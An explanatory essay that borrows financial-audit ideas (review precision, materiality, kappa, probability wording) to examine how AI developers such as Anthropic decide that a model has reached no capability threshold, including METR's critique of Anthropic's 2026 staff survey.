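# Review precision for qualitative AI safety judgments

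## What does the precision of a review mean in a financial audit?

In financial auditing, the precision of a review means how small an error it would catch. A finance chief who would notice a $1 million error in the quarterly accounts reviews them more precisely than one who would notice only errors of $10 million or more. Companies depend on such reviews to keep errors out of their published accounts, and an auditor who relies on the reviews has to know how large an error they could miss.

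Companies that develop advanced AI systems also depend on reviews. Their executives read reports on what a new model can do and sign off on conclusions such as "no capability threshold reached" or "safeguards adequate". A wrong conclusion could do far more harm than a wrong line in the accounts, but it is not obvious how to measure the size of the error. Auditors developed the idea of precision for an easier case, in which an error is usually an amount of money.

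### Why a signature is not enough

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's management to assess every year whether its internal control over financial reporting works. Internal control means the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also give an opinion on whether these controls work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for this work and inspects how audit firms carry it out.

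Many of the procedures that auditors test are management review controls, in which a responsible person reads a result or report and must notice and follow up what is wrong with it. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) gives common examples: comparing actual spending with the budget, comparing one period with another, and reviewing estimates such as the fair value of an asset. Fogarty and colleagues held 32 interviews with finance staff at eight public companies and with those companies' auditors. They point out that such a control depends heavily on the reviewer's own judgment, and that a manager under pressure to meet an earnings target may discount bad news.

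The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) says that a reviewer's signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works as a control. If the auditor's own checks of the accounts find no misstatements, the review may have caught them all, or there may have been none to catch. The auditor therefore has to test the review directly, and a large part of that test is working out how big an error could get past it.

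The precision of a review determines how much other testing the auditor must do. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, an auditor who finds that a company-wide review is precise enough to address a given risk need not test any other control over that risk. If the review would only reveal a breakdown somewhere lower in the company, the auditor may reduce the other tests but cannot skip them. An auditor who overestimates a review's precision may therefore rely on a review that misses an error and leave untested the control that might have caught it.

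Auditors have often tested management reviews poorly. A report on the PCAOB's 2010 inspections covered 309 audits. In 46 of them (15 percent), inspectors concluded that the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on internal control. In 39 of those 46, the firm also lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the accounts. Inspectors frequently cited weak testing of management reviews among the failings, but the PCAOB alert gives no separate count for it.

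### Materiality

Whether a review is precise enough depends on materiality, the size of misstatement that would matter to a reasonable reader of the accounts. The legal test for materiality sets no numerical threshold. Under the US Supreme Court's reading of securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information.

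In *AS 2105*, the PCAOB requires an auditor planning an audit to express materiality for the accounts as a whole as "a specified amount". The auditor then sets a lower amount, the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts and locations, because several errors that are each too small to matter can together exceed the amount that does. The PCAOB also acknowledges that an error may be material for reasons other than its size, but says that designing procedures to find such errors is ordinarily not practical.

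Regulators have warned against using the amount as the only test of materiality. A common rule of thumb holds that a misstatement under 5 percent of the relevant item is immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, considered a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4 percent, with no single item misstated by more than 5 percent. They concluded that management may not assume these errors are immaterial. They accepted the percentage as a first step but listed circumstances in which a smaller error could still be material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan agreement.

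The figure can also overstate an item's importance. Finance staff told Fogarty and colleagues that auditors put a lot of effort into write-downs of goodwill (the premium a company paid for businesses it bought), which are large in dollars but which investors often ignore. These complaints come from people at eight companies who bear the cost of the audit, but they fit the SEC staff's point that an amount is an imperfect proxy for a judgment about what readers care about.

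### The six factors

The 2013 alert lists six factors that affect how precise a review is. One uses the word "assertion", which in auditing means a claim implicit in the accounts, for example that the customers' debts on the balance sheet exist or are valued correctly.

| Factor | A review is more precise when... | Needs an amount? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | its purpose is to prevent or detect misstatements, beyond identifying and explaining differences | No |
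| Level of aggregation | the reviewer looks at finer detail, such as revenue by product line instead of the company total | No |
| Consistency of performance | the reviewer does it routinely and in the same way | No |
| Correlation to relevant assertions | it bears directly on the claim that might be false | No |
| Predictability of expectations | the reviewer can forecast the figure closely enough for a material error to stand out | Yes |
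| Criteria for investigation | the difference that triggers a query is small relative to materiality | Yes |

The last column is an interpretation of the list, and the distinction it draws is not perfectly sharp. An auditor can use objective, aggregation, consistency and correlation to rank two reviews without any figures. For example, reviewing revenue by location is normally more precise than reviewing total revenue, whatever the company's size. In the PCAOB's example of correlation, a check on the recorded amounts of customers' debts may not reveal that the overdue debts are worth less than the books show. An auditor can see that weakness without knowing how many dollars are at stake.

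But a ranking does not establish that either review is good enough. The auditor also needs to know the criteria for investigation and the predictability of expectations. The first is an amount that can be compared with materiality, and the second is how far off the forecast might be. The PCAOB prescribes no figure for either. Its staff say only that a control that triggers investigation near the materiality threshold is less precise than one with a lower trigger.

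### A worked example

The alert illustrates the test with a company that has four similar branches. Each month, each branch's controller compares expenses with the previous year's and with the forecast, investigates differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer (CFO), and discusses the results with the CFO. The auditor asks, among other things, whether the threshold is low enough to reveal errors that would be material alone or in combination. The auditor also repeats the analysis for a selection of months and compares the results with the controller's. The alert gives no dollar amounts, so the following figures are invented.

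Suppose that materiality is $5 million. A controller reviews the annual results of ten business units and queries a unit only if its figure differs from the forecast by more than $1 million, a fifth of materiality. Now suppose that every unit has overstated its profit by $0.9 million. The controller queries none of them, and the accounts are wrong by $9 million, nearly twice materiality.

With *n* units and a trigger of *t*, the largest total that can pass unseen is *n* × *t*. To keep it below materiality *M*, the company needs

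*t* < *M* / *n*

which here means a trigger below $0.5 million. At $0.4 million, the unseen total cannot exceed 10 × $0.4 million = $4 million. That leaves $1 million of room for errors elsewhere in the accounts.

This ceiling assumes that the forecasts are accurate. The controller sees only the gap between the recorded figure and the forecast, not the error itself. If the forecast for each unit is $0.3 million too high, an overstatement of $0.7 million produces a gap of only $0.4 million and does not trigger a query. Ten such overstatements total $7 million, so the review again misses a material error even though the trigger has not changed. In general, the ceiling is *n* × (*t* + *d*), where *d* is the amount by which each forecast may be off in the same direction as the error. Predictability therefore has to be stated as an amount, just as the trigger is. The PCAOB staff caution that,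 for accounts that are complex or hard to predict, comparison with a budget might not be precise enough and the auditor may have to test other controls as well.

If the ten errors are independent, they will rarely all be in the same direction and all fall just below the trigger, so their total is likely to be far below the ceiling. The total can come closer to the ceiling if the errors have a common cause, for example when head office sends all ten units the same wrong instruction about depreciation, or if they are deliberate. The SEC staff discuss managers who misstate earnings by an amount just short of a percentage threshold. A second check on the combined figure would help in both cases, since a $9 million gap in the total is easy to see. It would be a poor replacement for the check on each unit, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total.

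The arithmetic also covers only which differences the controller notices. A low trigger achieves nothing if the controller queries a gap of $0.6 million and then accepts whatever explanation comes back, so auditors also examine how the controller resolved the differences.

### The vocabulary of AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe dangers it watches for and how it plans to manage them. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

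The frameworks pair capability thresholds with safeguards. A capability threshold describes a level of AI ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are necessary. Anthropic's policy has one for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Safeguards are technical and organisational measures meant to prevent such harm. They include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), limits on who may use less restricted versions of a model, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

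Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering the evidence on its models' abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Its experts draft the report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans go ahead. An auditor would call their review a management review control.

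Outside reviewers sometimes examine the evidence too. One is METR, a nonprofit that is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. In 2026 it analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about eleven weeks, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish on its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

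This process produces a verdict on the model, "no threshold reached", and a verdict on the protections around it, "safeguards adequate". A developer's formal verdict on whether the model has reached a threshold is called its determination.

An auditor would want to know how large an error the reviewers could miss in either verdict, but there is no unit for measuring such an error. For example, Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend on whether a model could "significantly help" someone. Anthropic gives some figures for these thresholds, such as the budget of a well-resourced team, but they describe who might misuse a model and don't measure how much help counts as significant. Nobody can therefore say how large an underestimate must be for the review to catch it. (Its threshold for automated AI research does mention a doubling in the pace of progress, a harder case that needs separate treatment.)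 The errors also can't be added together as dollars can. If the reviewers overlook one worrying test result and read one expert's opinion too generously, the two mistakes have no sum, so there is no *M* to divide by the number of places where a mistake could occur.

"Safeguards adequate" has the same difficulty. A developer can measure how often a classifier blocks a dangerous request, but the verdict is about whether that rate is good enough. For the weapons threshold quoted above, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but its policy has no scale for the strength of an argument. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, writing that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that one party's idea of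 good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

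## What can precision mean when the judgment has no amount?

In the example of the ten business units, the controller queries any unit whose profit differs from the forecast by more than $0.4 million. That figure is both the smallest error the controller should catch in a unit and the threshold for asking questions. An auditor with the same accounts and figure can also check the controller's work by redoing the comparison to see which units the controller should have queried.

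An executive who signs "no capability threshold reached" has no such figure. The jobs still need doing, and taking them separately makes it easier to see what could do them.

### Replacing the amount

A developer could set the smallest error that a review should catch by describing two cases that differ slightly and stating in advance that they call for different verdicts. This doesn't require measuring how much more dangerous one case is than the other. Suppose a company tests whether its model can guide untrained volunteers through a dangerous laboratory procedure. In file A, the volunteers succeed, but only after an expert corrects several of the model's mistakes. File B is identical except that they succeed with the model alone. If the company has written down that A means "not reached" and B means "reached", a reviewer who signs "not reached" on file B has missed an error that the review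 should catch.

The reviewer can use a list of events to decide when to investigate. The company might require questions whenever a volunteer succeeds without an expert's help, or whenever an outside specialist disagrees with the draft verdict, regardless of what else is in the file. An amount has one advantage over a list, because the $0.4 million trigger responds to a wrong figure whatever the cause, while a list covers only the events its writers foresaw.

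A second person can check the first person's judgment only if the first leaves a record. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets a test for such records in *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), its standard for checking what companies report about matters such as emissions and working conditions. The file must allow an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job to understand the tests, the evidence, the conclusions and the significant judgments behind them. Such a record provides less precision than an amount. A second controller who applies the $0.4 million trigger will query the same units as the first, whereas a practitioner who reads a good file will understand how a colleague reached a conclusion but might still have reached a different one.

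An amount also lets one change adjust every job that depends on it. If the chief financial officer lowers the trigger to $0.3 million, the controller has to catch smaller errors and the auditor's check becomes stricter. Without an amount, a developer who adds an event to the list of triggers but leaves the described cases unchanged will make reviewers investigate more often, but may not change any verdicts.

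### Discrimination and reproducibility

When a verdict has no amount, precision can mean discrimination and reproducibility together. Discrimination is the smallest change in the facts that flips the verdict. Reproducibility is how consistently competent reviewers independently reach the same verdict from the same file.

One way to test discrimination is to change a single fact in a file and see whether the verdict changes. A reviewer who signs "not reached" on file A and "reached" on file B can tell them apart. A less precise reviewer might sign "not reached" on both and change to "reached" only if every volunteer succeeded at the first attempt.

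This gives only a partial order of reviewers, but it doesn't require a unit. A reviewer who separates every pair of files that another separates, and some other pairs as well, discriminates more finely. But if one reviewer notices small changes in test results and another notices small changes in expert opinion, neither ranks above the other, because there is no way to convert one kind of evidence into the other. The best available way to describe how finely a review discriminates is therefore to list the differences it can detect.

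Discrimination is different from strictness. A cautious reviewer may switch to "reached" earlier than a relaxed one, even if both respond to equally small changes near their own thresholds. Those changes must also be in facts that matter to the judgment, so a verdict that flips because someone rewrote the summary in a gloomier tone doesn't show discrimination.

A flip in the verdict from one file to another means little if the verdicts aren't reproducible. If reviewers already split on file A, a different verdict on file B may come from the change in the facts or from the change of reviewer. But reproducibility is easy to achieve on its own, since reviewers who sign "not reached" on every file agree perfectly while missing every change in the facts that should alter the verdict.

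Reviewers can agree with each other and respond to small differences in the evidence, and still be wrong. Suppose two reviewers treat a failed test as proof that the model lacks an ability. They may respond to small differences between sets of test results, and they will agree with each other even on files where the model failed only because the testers gave it poor instructions. Finding out whether they are right requires files for which somebody already knows the correct verdict.

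### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of reproducibility is the share of files on which two reviewers agree. It can mislead badly when one of the verdicts is rare, as "threshold reached" may well be. Suppose that two reviewers read the same 100 files separately, with these invented results:

| | Second reviewer: "not reached" | Second reviewer: "reached" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
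| First reviewer: "not reached" | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First reviewer: "reached" | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 files out of 100, but each of them says "reached" on only 10, so they would agree on most files even without reading them. If both assigned verdicts at random in these proportions, they would both say "not reached" on about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the files and both say "reached" on about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of about 82% agreement.

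Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts this chance component:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, so these two reviewers' agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect.

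Kappa is low here because the disagreements fall on the files that matter most. At least one reviewer says "reached" on 16 files, and they agree on only 4 of those. When the first reviewer says "reached", the second agrees only four times in ten. The raw agreement is high because both reviewers say "not reached" on the other 84 files. If the verdicts had split evenly, with both reviewers saying "reached" on 44 files and "not reached" on another 44, the raw agreement would still be 88%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

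If the second reviewer instead signed "not reached" on every file without opening it, raw agreement with the first reviewer would rise from 88% to 90%, but kappa would fall to zero.

Kappa has its own problems when positives are very rare. Suppose both reviewers say "not reached" on 98 files, and each says "reached" on one file that the other marks "not reached". They disagree on only two files, yet kappa is slightly below zero. This reflects that they never agreed on a positive, but two files are far too few to show whether they could. Even in the first example, with 100 files and a kappa of 0.33, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.7. A developer that assesses a few models a year will not collect enough real files to estimate how reproducible its reviews are, and would have to prepare some for the purpose.

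Kappa also doesn't measure correctness. If "reached" was the right verdict for 20 of the files and both reviewers gave it to only the same 10 of them, kappa would be 1 even though both had missed half of the dangerous models.

### When a small error matters

Auditors already make judgments that they cannot base on an amount alone. The SEC staff's 1999 bulletin on materiality lists nine circumstances in which a small misstatement may matter, such as when it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, helps managers qualify for a bonus, or conceals an unlawful transaction.

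Many of these are yes-or-no questions that a second person can check. Several also concern errors that move the company across a threshold that matters to someone else, such as zero profit or a bonus target. A $10,000 error can be material if the company would have missed the threshold by $5,000 without it. The staff have marked places where a review needs fine discrimination, because a small change in the facts may require a different verdict.

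The list only partly helps with a judgment that has no amount, though. It applies to errors in figures, and the SEC staff note that they do not address whether events may matter to investors for non-financial reasons. The list is also not exhaustive, and the staff do not explain how to weigh one circumstance against another.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, declined in 1980 to issue general numerical guides to materiality because it believed no general standard could capture everything that goes into an experienced person's judgment. The evidence it considered was contradictory. One study showed that auditors' materiality judgments were not uniform, while another suggested that many auditors used a rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent of net income.

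The bulletin also repeats the FASB's principle that the less precisely anyone can estimate an item, the larger the deviation that may count as immaterial. An error that matters in the bills a company owes its suppliers may be trivial in an estimate of its losses from lawsuits. This is reasonable for accounts, because investors cannot expect a precise estimate of losses that are inherently uncertain. The principle would transfer badly to AI safety, because a reviewer would allow the largest errors for the abilities that are hardest to measure, even though those abilities could cause no less harm.

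### "Probable", "reasonably possible" and "remote"

US accounting rules express the likelihood of losing a lawsuit entirely in words. Under the rules on loss contingencies (ASC 450), a company that is being sued records a loss in its accounts if the loss is "probable" and it can estimate the amount. If the loss is only "reasonably possible", the company describes it in the notes to the accounts. If the loss is "remote", the company generally doesn't have to mention it.

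As Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* points out, the official definitions of these terms contain no quantitative thresholds:

- "Probable" means that the event is likely to occur.
- "Reasonably possible" means that the chance is more than remote but less than likely.
- "Remote" means that the chance is slight.

Each definition replaces one word with another. The wording comes from an older FASB standard, Statement No. 5, which most of the research calls FAS 5 or SFAS 5.

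The PCAOB uses the same terms to grade weaknesses in a company's controls. A material weakness exists if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time, and a possibility counts as reasonable if it is either "reasonably possible" or "probable" in the FAS 5 sense. The judgment does not depend on whether a misstatement has actually occurred. The auditor can make it without assigning a percentage, even though a single material weakness normally obliges the auditor to issue an adverse opinion on the company's internal control.

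The PCAOB adds a second test, in which the auditor considers what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". If the weakness might prevent such officials from concluding that they have reasonable assurance about the records, the auditor must treat it as an indicator of a material weakness. The test relies on an imagined reader's judgment instead of a number, much as the legal test for materiality relies on a reasonable investor's.

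### How differently accountants read the words

Researchers have tested whether accountants attach similar probabilities to these words. Harrison and Tomassini (1989), in *Judging the probability of a contingent loss*, asked 45 experienced auditors from the eight largest accounting firms where one FAS 5 category ends and the next begins. On average, they put the boundary between "remote" and "reasonably possible" at 16% and the one between "reasonably possible" and "probable" at 68%. They agreed more closely on the first boundary, which is mildly reassuring for audits of internal control because that boundary separates a material weakness from a lesser weakness.

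Other studies found very different results for the middle category. Capriotti and Waldrup (2005), in *Miscommunication Of Uncertainties In Financial Statements*, had 81 bank loan officers, who read accounts for a living, mark the range of probabilities each phrase covers. Shying, in *Auditors interpretations of 'in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, asked 55 auditors of manager rank or above in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore for the lowest probability they would attach to each of 20 phrases.

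| Study | Measure | "Remote" | "Reasonably possible" | "Probable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and Tomassini | Average boundaries | Below 16% | 16% to 68% | Above 68% |
| Capriotti and Waldrup | Average ranges | 5% to 17% | 50% to 69% | 66% to 85% |
| Shying | Average minimum, by country | 9% to 12% | 55% to 65% | 62% to 63% |

The loan officers' ranges leave a gap between 17% and 50%. The official definitions allow no gap, because anything more than remote and less than likely is reasonably possible. The method probably explains much of the difference from Harrison and Tomassini's results. They asked for the boundaries between adjacent categories, so the middle category had to cover everything between the other two. People who see "reasonably possible" by itself seem to take it to mean something close to an even chance or better.

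The difference could change the outcome of an audit. If a control has a 30% chance of letting a material error through, an auditor who takes "reasonably possible" to mean at least 16% will find a material weakness and issue an adverse opinion, while one who takes it to mean at least 55% will not. Both auditors could sign the same sentence in good faith, although the first reading is closer to the definition unless 30% counts as a "slight" chance.

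Averages also hide disagreement between individuals. The Malaysian auditors in Shying's survey set a minimum for "reasonably possible" that averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Auditors in Singapore set a higher average minimum for "reasonably possible" (65%) than for "probable" (62%), the reverse of the order in the US definitions. The three countries' standards largely followed the international ones and the auditors saw the phrases without context, so the survey cannot show how they would have decided a real case.

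One of Shying's comparisons bears on whether a written definition helps, because the international standard on provisions defines "probable" as "more likely than not". On average, the 55 auditors set the minimum probability at 63% for "probable" and 56% for "more likely than not", a statistically significant difference. If they applied their reading of "probable" in their work, they would fail to record some liabilities that the definition covers. Their answers also varied less for "more likely than not" (a standard deviation of 8 points, against 13 for "probable"), perhaps because the phrase itself points to 50%.

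Many of the loan officers did not know the official definitions either. When Capriotti and Waldrup offered them five candidate definitions for each term, 61% chose the official one for "remote", 32% for "reasonably possible" and 18% for "probable", which is close to the 20% expected from guessing.

In the main part of that experiment, each loan officer rated the riskiness of a loan applicant, then learned of a possible loss from a lawsuit and rated the applicant again. They raised their ratings most when the loss was described as "reasonably possible" or 50% to 70% likely, and less when it was described as "probable" or 70% to 90% likely, although the evidence for that last difference was weak. In follow-up calls, some explained that they had assumed a probable loss was already in the accounts, so they had read the word partly as a signal of what the company had done about the loss. Percentages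 led to larger increases than words did at every level. The results nevertheless did not support the claim that the vagueness of the words harms decisions.

The international standards use at least 32 different terms of likelihood. AASB and KASB's *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015) reports a larger survey on such terms, in which staff of the Australian and Korean standard setters questioned more than 600 auditors and preparers of accounts. The respondents did not distinguish "unlikely" from "highly unlikely", and they tended to read "probably" more conservatively for liabilities than for assets. Some distinctions disappeared in translation because a single Korean expression stands for both "probable" and "likely". The staff recommended using fewer terms. IAS Plus' *KASB and AASB publish final study on the influence of cultural background* (2016) reported that the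 final findings were consistent with the earlier ones. If an author adds "highly" or "significantly" to a safety threshold to create another grade, readers may not notice the difference.

Researchers disagree about how much the circumstances of a case affect auditors' interpretation of probability terms. Harrison and Tomassini found that the auditors' boundaries generally did not depend on the type of loss. *Context-dependence of auditors' interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 probability expressions* (Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) found that audit managers attached a higher probability to "probable" when the event was more common. The FASB had intended the word to mean the same thing in every context.

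Members of a profession can also agree with each other while disagreeing with the people who rely on their work. Aharony and Dotan (2004), in *A Comparative Analysis of Auditor, Manager and Financial Analyst Interpretations*, found that managers and auditors gave very similar numerical readings of "remote" and "probable", while financial analysts read both words more conservatively. A kappa calculated from managers' and auditors' verdicts could therefore be high even if companies left out losses that analysts wanted to know about. The same could happen at an AI developer if the drafters and reviewers of a risk report share an understanding of "significant" that outsiders would reject.

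Numbers do seem to reduce the variation. In *Improving consistency in interpreting SFAS 5 probability phrases* (Du, Stevens and McEnroe, 2011), people's readings of the phrases varied less when each had a numerical value printed beside it. In the reverse task, reported in *Numeric-to-verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5* (Du and Stevens, 2011), participants chose a phrase for each of 11 probabilities, and their choices showed clear thresholds for recording and disclosing a loss. So the phrases may work quite well as labels for people who start from a number. A reviewer deciding whether a model "significantly" helps an attacker has no number to start from, and printing one beside the word would not make the model's help any easier to estimate.

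### When is a criterion good enough to check against?

The IAASB's sustainability standard deals more directly with judgments in words, because companies' sustainability reports mix figures, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, with descriptions, such as an account of how the board oversees climate risk. The standard requires the practitioner to "determine" materiality for the figures but only to "consider" it for the descriptions. For the figures, the practitioner must also set performance materiality, a lower working amount with the same purpose as tolerable misstatement in a financial audit. For the descriptions, the practitioner sets no such amount but records the factors that affected the judgment.

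For these disclosures, the IAASB in effect relies on the record to do only part of what a money threshold does. A later reviewer can see from the record which factors the practitioner considered, but cannot tell from the standard how small an error in a description the practitioner should have caught. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) offers explanations and examples to make practitioners' understanding of materiality more consistent, but does not change the requirements.

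The standard is more demanding about the criteria that a company reports against. Before accepting the work, the practitioner has to evaluate whether they are suitable, and the IAASB uses five characteristics that also appear in ISAE 3000, its general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results:

- **Relevance:** the criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions.
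- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners can apply them to similar cases with reasonably consistent results.
- **Neutrality:** they are free from bias.
- **Understandability:** readers can tell what they mean.

Reliability in this sense is close to reproducibility. The list has no separate item for discrimination, the ability to tell different cases apart. A criterion that could only distinguish harmless models from catastrophic ones might still be complete, reliable, neutral and easy to understand, so the practitioner would have to object that it was too coarse to be relevant.

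These requirements apply even when the company writes its own criteria, as AI developers do with their capability thresholds. A practitioner who judged Anthropic's "significantly help" by the five characteristics would probably have the least trouble with relevance and the most with reliability. The research on "probable" gives some reason to expect that competent people would set the threshold at different points, and "significantly help" lacks even the 0 to 100% scale that "probable" refers to.

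In sustainability work, if the criteria are unsuitable and the company cannot fix them, the practitioner must turn down the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. A practitioner who discovers the problem after accepting must consider withdrawing where the law allows. One who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

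## How do AI developers decide that no capability threshold has been reached?

To decide whether its newest model has reached a capability threshold, an AI developer compares the evidence with a sentence in its own safety framework. The decision often depends on how the developer interprets one or two words in that sentence. The developer has to decide even if the threshold is vague, whereas an assurance practitioner can turn down a job if a company's criteria are too vague to apply consistently.

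### The words that carry the judgment

The table compares the thresholds of three developers. The wording comes from the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI has a "high" and a "critical" level in each area, and the table gives the "high" one. The words that a reviewer has to interpret are in bold.

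| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | **Significantly help** people with basic technical training to make known weapons; **functionally substitute** for scarce experts in developing new ones | Give novices **meaningful** assistance that enables them to create known threats | Give actors with low to medium resources help that leads to additional harm at a **severe** scale |
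| Cyber | No threshold | Automate attacks on **reasonably hardened** targets, or the discovery and use of **operationally relevant** vulnerabilities | Give **sufficient** help with **high-impact** attacks to cause additional harm at a severe scale |
| AI research | Fully automate or **dramatically accelerate** the work of large, top-tier research teams | Have the effect of giving every researcher a **highly performant** mid-career engineer as an assistant | **Substantially** accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates |

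"Meaningful" and "substantially" are vague in the same way as "significantly". Two reviewers may agree that a model cut a novice's work from ten weeks to seven and still disagree about whether that is enough. "Substitute" is easier to check, because a reviewer can ask whether the team still needed the expert, but it is still hard to decide which of the expert's tasks the model has to take over, and how well.

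Any claim about how much a model helps also needs a baseline. OpenAI measures the help novices get against the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, but Anthropic gives no baseline in its threshold for known weapons. Without a fixed date, each model might seem to add only a little to the one before, and these small additions could add up to a large change that no single review catches.

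Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so when it concludes that its models have reached no threshold, the conclusion excludes cyber abilities, which both of the other developers cover. The AI blogger Zvi pointed out the omission in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, after the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. He wondered whether Anthropic had dropped the category because its models would pass every test.

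### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic used to leave less to interpretation. Its first policy, from 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance and on a sixfold buffer meant to stop a model from crossing a threshold between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed evaluations with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that a model is far enough from the threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped the buffer because the science was not mature enough to show how large it should be.

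With an argument, reviewers can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the tests, but a second reviewer has no result to recompute. Zvi objects that a company with enough at stake can always produce a safety case that convinces itself. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision.

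### A verdict that rested on sixteen people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains the first verdicts under the rewritten policy. The company judged that its models did not meet the threshold for automated research and rated the risk of a catastrophe from this source "very low". The most capable of these models at the time was Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's tests had become much less useful for ruling the threshold out. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal machine-learning suite, so a much stronger model would score about the same. It solved an average of about 21 of the 45 hard software problems in a public set. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been steady, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

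For a second internal suite, Anthropic had a written threshold of 0.6, which the suite's designer had chosen by judgment. A score below 0.6 would rule out that the model could match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, slightly above the threshold.

Once the model crossed that line, this test could no longer rule out even the lower ability. That did not necessarily mean the model had reached the threshold, which concerns large, top-tier teams. But the risk report does not explain what should follow when a model passes the line. By contrast, a controller whose trigger is $0.4 million knows that a gap of $0.41 million requires a query. Anthropic's verdict came to depend mainly on a survey.

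Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff, from both research and infrastructure roles, whether it was more than 50% likely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding tools. The company reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

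### What METR found in the survey

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, began an official review of this part of the report in March 2026 and published it in May. It had access to the survey questions and to summaries of how Anthropic followed up on the answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each problem by how much it weakens the case:

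| Problem with the survey | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest probability on offer was "<50% chance" | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The wording may have encouraged answers that understated the model | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk | Minor |

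The coarse answer options reduced the survey's precision the most. If all 16 respondents privately put the probability at 40%, each would choose the lowest answer, and Anthropic could truthfully report that nobody thought the model met the standard. The result would be the same if they all put the probability at 1%, even though the two probabilities call for very different precautions. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

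The sample size is less of a problem than it looks. If Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and all had answered "no", the largest share *p* of the staff who might disagree, at 95% confidence, would follow from

(1 − *p*)^16 = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 17%. A bigger sample would shrink that figure, but it would only measure staff opinion more precisely. METR's previous trials of AI's effect on software developers had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately, and it was especially doubtful about people estimating the limits of a model they had barely used. A survey of 1,600 people could have the same fault.

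The follow-up is more troubling, although METR graded it as minor. Five of the 16 respondents first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may well be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. However, Anthropic did not follow up with anyone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely", so the process could remove false alarms but not find dangers that respondents had missed.

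One of the five never directly answered the original question. Anthropic had reported the result as though all 16 had said "no", and it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report one missing answer and 15 people who, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR dropped this objection from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

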